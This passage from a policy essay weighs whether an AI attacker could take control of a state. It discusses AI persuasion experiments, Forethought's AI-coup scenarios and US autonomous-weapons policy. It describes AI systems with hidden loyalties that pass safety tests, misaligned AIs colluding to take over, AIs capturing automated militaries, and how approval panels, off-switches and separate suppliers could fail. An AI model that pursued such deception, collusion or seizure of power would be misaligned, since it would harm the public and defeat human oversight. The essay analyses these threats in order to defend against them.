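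The optimist's case is therefore strongest against an AI that attacks openly. A hidden attacker might avoid provoking a rally, but secrecy would limit what it could do. If it needed help from twenty officials, and each independently had a 5 percent chance of reporting the approach, the probability that nobody reported it would be only about 36 percent. The attacker could reduce the damage by choosing people who already had something to hide and using a different false identity with each, so that one report would not expose the rest. But it would have to give up the open threats and displays of power that helped Washington in Caracas.

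### What experiments on AI persuasion have found

Pessimists also expect an AI to be able to persuade people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues had AI systems and skilled humans hold text conversations with nearly 7,000 people. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, raised people's agreement with a policy statement by about 8 points on a 100-point scale. AI raised it by nearly 5 points more than the debaters did. When the researchers limited the AI to human typing speed and message length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it, so its advantage seems to come from supplying a lot of information quickly.

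AI can also change what people do. When people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, AI raised more than three times as much extra money as professional canvassers did. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that a conversation with an AI made participants 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. The same research found no correlation between an AI's effects on attitudes and its effects on behaviour.

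Much of the persuasive effect fades. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36 to 42 percent of it remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the average shift in attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

Secret persuasion has worked much less well so far. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday use. For eight weeks, some of the chatbots quietly argued against their user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. This moved support for a specific proposal by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero, while one openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points. The main difficulty was raising the subject. Four in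 ten people in the secret-persuasion group never encountered the argument, even though the researchers had added features to encourage talk about the economy. Users of the altered chatbots also rated them as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using them.

These results are far from showing that an AI could turn a general or a cabinet minister. The participants were paid volunteers who risked nothing by changing their minds, whereas an official who defects may risk prison or death. Pape's account of why insiders abandon rulers emphasises protection, which no number of facts about policy would provide. An AI would also have to get past whatever checks governments place on messages from strangers to their officials.

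The experiments could still understate the danger, because Velez and colleagues restrained their chatbot and the systems in all these studies were far less capable than the superhuman attacker assumed here. Such an attacker could also succeed without shifting average opinion, by studying a few dozen officials, picking those already frightened or ambitious, and combining argument with money or blackmail. None of the experiments tested anything like this, so they neither confirm nor rule out the pessimist's claim.

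### A successor who complies

An AI that cannot win over most of an elite might need to control only the person at the top. In the pessimist's version of Venezuela, the attacker removes a leader, lets an accepted deputy take over by the normal procedure, and then controls the deputy through threats, payments or advice he has come to depend on. Elite commitment, succession capacity and delegated authority would all still work, but they would now benefit the attacker. This challenges the optimist reading more seriously than a larger first strike would, because better succession rules would not prevent it.

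Unlike Rodríguez, the successor would have to keep the arrangement secret. Venezuelan officials knew what Washington was demanding and could judge whether compliance was in their interest. If a president's colleagues discovered that he was taking orders from an AI, he might lose the acceptance that made him useful to it. The more unusual the AI's demands, the more likely his colleagues would be to wonder about his motives. They might accept an order to leave certain computers running as ordinary policy, but not an order to disband the army.

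The successor might also stop complying. In 2019 Nursultan Nazarbayev, who had ruled Kazakhstan for 29 years, handed the presidency to his chosen successor, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, but kept much of his power as chairman of the Security Council. When mass protests broke out in January 2022, Tokayev forced Nazarbayev out of that post and arrested powerful figures linked to him, including the intelligence chief. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz write that the Kazakh elite rushed to declare their loyalty to Tokayev to be on the winning side. A superhuman attacker would probably watch its successor more closely than Nazarbayev did. But it would have to control the successor for as long as it needed people to carry out his orders, and he would have strong reasons to try to escape that control.

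## Whether automation would weaken the structural limits

An attacker that secretly controlled a president would still need soldiers and officials to carry out his orders, and some might refuse. Nearly all the structural limits depend on people like these. Elite commitment is the loyalty of particular officers and officials, delegated authority needs someone to act on it, and a rally helps only if public support matters. If machines took over much of the work of armies and governments, these limits could weaken even if the constitution and the line of succession stayed the same.

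### Soldiers who cannot refuse

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) gives the fullest version of this argument. Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, worries mainly about human plotters, such as heads of state, generals and AI company executives. Even dictators have always relied on other people to fight, govern and produce, and Forethought calls human reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders a crucial check on power. Fully replacing those people with machines loyal to one person would remove that check.

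Such loyalty could arise without anyone planning a coup. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a country under threat hurriedly buys robot soldiers. The head of state, who is also commander-in-chief, insists that they obey his orders. Their designers train them to follow both the law and the head of state but don't specify which takes priority, so the robots sometimes obey illegal orders.

Forethought also describes AI systems with a secret loyalty, which would pass a military's safety tests while serving somebody else, perhaps the head of the company that made them. If these systems helped design their successors, they could pass the loyalty on. When Forethought published its report, developers could already train AI systems to deceive users about their intentions, but the deception was basic and easy to detect. A small group with much better AI than everyone else might also hack into a state's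 automated forces or secretly build its own. Partial automation of the army could be enough, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could stop the rest from intervening.

The July 1944 plot against Hitler failed partly because General Fromm refused to help and Major Remer changed sides after a telephone call. If the Reserve Army had consisted of machines that obeyed anyone with the right codes, plotters who held those codes would have needed neither man. But if Hitler's headquarters had kept the codes, the plotters would have had no army. Automation would have made the outcome depend more on who controlled the command system and much less on what hundreds of officers decided that evening.

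### Follow-through without recruits

An AI attacker would start without an army, which is one of the best reasons to doubt that it could take control of a country by killing its leaders. But if the country had already automated its forces, the attacker could try to take them over instead of recruiting people or building machines. The captured forces could then hold the capital while automated offices kept collecting taxes and paying bills.

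The attacker would also be less vulnerable to a later rebellion like Manco Inca's, because it would no longer depend on officials who might change their minds. If robots could run the power stations and chip factories too, it would lose its main practical reason to keep people alive.

The sorting test counts elite commitment as a structural limit. An automated force relies on software instead of commitment, and a sufficiently able attacker might change that software. Automation could therefore turn this structural limit into an attacker's limit.

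Human plotters might even help an AI take power. Forethought considers a coup staged with AI systems that the plotters wrongly believe are loyal. The coup might succeed, but the systems would then seize power for themselves.

Forethought acknowledges that the argument depends on much better technology than existed in 2025, including robots that can fully replace soldiers. Until such robots exist, automated forces will need people to refuel, repair and arm them, and those people can refuse orders. But fewer people would be in a position to refuse, and a plotter might find it easier to win over a few hundred technicians than an entire army.

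### Guarding against capture and paralysis

Forethought proposes training military AI to obey the law and refuse to take part in coups. A well-trained system might refuse more reliably than frightened soldiers. Forethought also wants governments to divide control, so that no one person can direct enough machines to seize power. Orders to large groups of machines could pass through human officers at several levels, or need approval from several senior people. More speculatively, governments could forbid autonomous weapons from firing on the country's citizens and have human troops handle any domestic insurrection.

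These safeguards mainly address misuse of power by someone who is alive and in office. Decapitation would raise a different problem, because a machine can follow the law most easily when everyone agrees who holds lawful authority. Forethought admits that it is unclear what an AI should do when authorities disagree about what is legal, and killing a president and most of the possible successors could cause such a disagreement. A force that refused all orders until a court settled the dispute would be hard for a usurper to use, but it would not defend the country in the meantime.

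Requiring several approvals creates a similar problem, because an attacker can block an order by killing the people who must approve it. Suppose a large operation needs the consent of all five members of a panel, and each has a 10 percent chance of being dead or out of contact. If those chances are independent, the panel can act only 59 percent of the time. If any three members are enough, it can act 99 percent of the time, but a plotter then needs to win over three people instead of five.

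Forethought also recommends a remote off-switch that people control and that does not depend on the AI's judgement. The switch could stop a coup by machines, but an attacker who gained control of it could disarm the country.

A determined leader could remove many of these protections. Forethought still expects them to help, because many people who might seize power would do so only if they had an easy opportunity.

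### Services that nobody can run by hand

The optimistic reading also depends on hospitals, power companies and town councils having staff who know how to keep them working without instructions from the capital. If a few AI systems took over most of that work, the staff who could improvise might retire without anyone training replacements.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes two ways shared automation can make a failure spread. In a common-mode failure, several services stop because they share a weakness. A hospital, a water company and a bank that all used one AI model might fail together, even if none depended on the others. In a cascade, one failure causes the next, as when a power cut stops the water pumps. Using different AI suppliers protects against the shared weakness but would not keep the pumps running in a power cut.

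Sienicki and Sienicki do not think automation necessarily makes a society more fragile. Spare capacity, varied systems and reliable fallbacks can make it more resilient, and AI can help people notice and repair faults. But a manual fallback works only if people have practised it. American legislators have begun to worry about this in the armed forces. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that a draft Senate defence bill would have the Pentagon study how AI affects the retention of "essential warfighter skills".

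Dependence on automation would help an attacker most by reducing its number of targets. If three shared systems replaced thousands of competent local managers, the attacker would have only three targets and might not have to find the country's leaders. The leaders could survive in their bunkers with nobody able to carry out their decisions. But an AI attacker might rely on the same electricity and computers, and would then have reason to take them over instead of shutting them down.

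### Buterin's reply

In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario with an ending where an AI called Consensus-1 gains control of the world and kills almost everyone in 2030. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the leading AI in the scenario becomes enormously more powerful while everyone else's defences barely improve. He thinks this conflicts with the scenario's own forecast that medicine will have cured ageing by 2029. If the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, he argues, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors and air filters.

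Buterin does not expect the defenders to win cleanly. He thinks it might be enough to give any attack a high chance of at least partly failing, because an AI that already held a powerful position would then have a lot to lose by trying. His argument has three preconditions:

- Local authorities, human or AI, run physical security, and the attacker does not control them all.
- The attacker cannot hack all their defences at once.
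- It does not control information so completely that nobody wants to prepare.

He thinks the first could go either way, since governments could all come to depend on one contractor or could build and run their own systems. He admits that he is more optimistic about defending against hacking than most security experts. An attacker with the only superhuman bug-finder would have an advantage at first, but once software developers had similar tools, they could fix flaws before releasing their code. He suggests protecting officials from persuasion by giving them AI advisers that are loyal to them and only slightly weaker than the persuader.

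Kokotajlo replied in comments on the forum LessWrong, under *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025). He accepted that such defences could prevent a decapitation strike from achieving total victory, but not that they would win the war that followed. In his example, France might make its power grid unhackable and still have to defeat a vast army of robots and drones built in the United States and China. Lukas Finnveden, who did much of the research for Forethought's report, similarly doubted that all the AI-equipped police forces in the United States together could match the national military.

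This objection is strong if the attacker already controls that military. Local defences would then protect people better against extinction or sudden paralysis than against conquest. They would be more useful earlier, when a failed attempt to gain control of the military might expose the attacker.

The commenters also disagreed about how much a six-month lead in AI would matter. Kokotajlo feared that defenders who were six months behind would lose, because the stronger AI might think of a strategy they had missed or sabotage their preparations. Tom Davidson, another Forethought researcher, thought the lead mattered less when physical infrastructure takes years to build. They may both be right about different kinds of attack, since six months makes more difference in hacking than in building factories.

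The most serious doubt is whether the defenders' AI would be on their side. Abram Demski pointed out that the best AIs in *AI 2027* are all allied and would also develop the defensive technology. They could fail to invent a defence that would stop them, or produce a poor version of it. Davidson suggested asking human experts to list promising defences themselves, so that a good idea missing from the AI's list would be a warning sign. Kokotajlo doubted that enough of a company's employees would agree on what the omission meant.

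Even AIs from rival companies might cooperate. Finnveden worried that several misaligned AIs, meaning ones whose goals conflict with what people want, could overthrow humanity and share the gains. Davidson replied that any one of them might do better by informing on the others, especially since people can offer legally enforceable deals. Human plotters face a similar risk from informers. Finnveden supported offering AIs such deals but did not think they would reliably prevent a takeover, partly because people might not be able to tell which of several very clever AIs was telling the truth.

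### Separate forces and separate systems

Forethought recommends that several independent AI projects supply a country's military systems, so that one compromised supplier could not give a plotter control of the whole force. Finnveden thought it plausible that governments would want several suppliers anyway, but he considered possible collusion between the AIs the more fundamental problem. Even without collusion, the value of separation depends on how hard each system is to capture. Suppose a country has ten equal automated forces, and an attacker must capture at least six to win. If all ten run the same system, an attacker with a 30 percent chance of breaking into it has a 30 percent chance of winning. If each force runs a different system, and the attacker has an independent 30 percent chance of breaking into each, the chance of winning falls to about 5 percent.

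Separation can also help the attacker. An attacker with a 70 percent chance of breaking into any given system would have about an 85 percent chance of capturing at least six of the ten forces, compared with 70 percent if they all ran one system. If the attacker needed only one force, because the other nine would stay in their barracks, even a 30 percent chance against each would give it a 97 percent chance of capturing at least one. Separate systems are therefore a good defence only if each is hard to capture and the uncaptured forces intervene quickly.

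They also have to be independent in practice. Forethought warns that several contractors might all use one company's AI to design their weapons, which could give all those weapons the same flaw or secret loyalty. Demski thought that even hundreds of AI companies would be less independent than they looked, because they would train their systems with similar methods on similar data.

Countries will automate at different speeds, so an attacker that captured one country's machines would still face human armies abroad. But Forethought expects military competition to push states towards automation. States that held back would keep soldiers who could refuse orders, but might be too weak to stop a neighbour that had automated, or an attacker that had captured that neighbour's machines.

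### How far automation had gone by late 2026

American forces still depended heavily on people. In the war on Iran, AI helped to recommend targets, but human leaders ran the campaign. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* described lethal autonomous weapons, which identify and destroy targets without manual human control, as not yet in widespread development. The AI company Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* reported that the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using any of the most advanced AI models inside autonomous weapons. Secret programmes may have gone further.

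American policy does not ban autonomous weapons. A Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but the Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that this does not mean a person must control the weapon. Someone must assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate by itself. That rule may be reasonable in a foreign war, but it offers less protection against a coup, because the person who decides to deploy the weapon could be the plotter.

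On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum to speed up the use of AI in national security. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), agencies must quickly adopt advanced models from several suppliers and keep their systems controllable under the constitutional chain of command. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* adds that the Pentagon had 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons. In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) worried that a rapid revision might cut testing or limit commanders' ability to exercise judgement.

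Using several suppliers is close to what Forethought recommends, but another part of the memorandum works against Forethought's advice on contracts. Forethought wanted companies to write safeguards into their contracts, because a government cannot change those terms alone. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, agencies must end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their technology. The government can now more easily replace a company that insists on safeguards.

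Congress was considering tighter rules. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill that would require that operators can supervise autonomous systems, stop them and take manual control. It would also create a repository of failures and near misses, and forbid using AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon. The Arms Control Association thought the bill's passage uncertain, and noted that the Pentagon office responsible for the testing faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds. A House version would extend the rules to software that plans operations or recommends targets, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. That extension matters because a person who approves hundreds of AI recommendations a day may rarely be able to refuse one.

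The Pentagon was also bringing its scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters, the Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that it should begin operating by 1 October 2027. The command's approved mission is largely to get unmanned systems built and sustained quickly, so it would not necessarily let one officer order every drone to attack. But buying drones through one organisation could mean that more of them share the same software and its flaws. Progress may be slower than the deadlines suggest. The Senate Appropriations Committee, in its statement on the 2027 defence budget, complained about the "lagging pace" at which the military bought innovative technology.

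There is less evidence about automation in government offices. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that guidance on writing military software with AI took effect on 8 September. Using AI to write software falls far short of replacing the officials who might refuse an illegal order. These documents describe only the United States, and other countries may have automated more or less.

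On this evidence, the United States had no army of machines for an attacker to take over in late 2026. But American policy favoured faster automation, and the strongest proposed safeguards were not yet law.

### Facts that would show the limits eroding

Counting drones or AI contracts would not reveal much, because a country can own a million drones that each need a human pilot.

- **Consent.** What share of a country's forces can act without the agreement of anyone except the commander? The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that international forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons, so governments could count them differently. It may be easier to ask how many people would have to cooperate before a force large enough to hold the capital could move. A fall from several thousand to a dozen would be a serious warning, even if the law had not changed.
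- **Maintenance.** Can the machines refuel, rearm and repair themselves, or do they stop within days if the technicians go home?
- **Independent suppliers.** How many separately developed AI models do the armed forces and essential services rely on? Ten contractors that all use the same model should count as one.
- **Manual fallbacks.** When did each essential service last run without its AI, for how long, and at what share of its normal output? A hospital that treats patients without AI for one weekend a year has much better evidence of resilience than one with a written plan.
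- **Refusal.** When an operator rejects an order in an exercise, does anything actually stop? If the system simply sends the order to somebody else, the operator no longer has a veto.

Governments would want to keep some of these figures secret, since they would also help an attacker. Legislators or independent inspectors could still check them in private, and repeat the checks as the systems changed.
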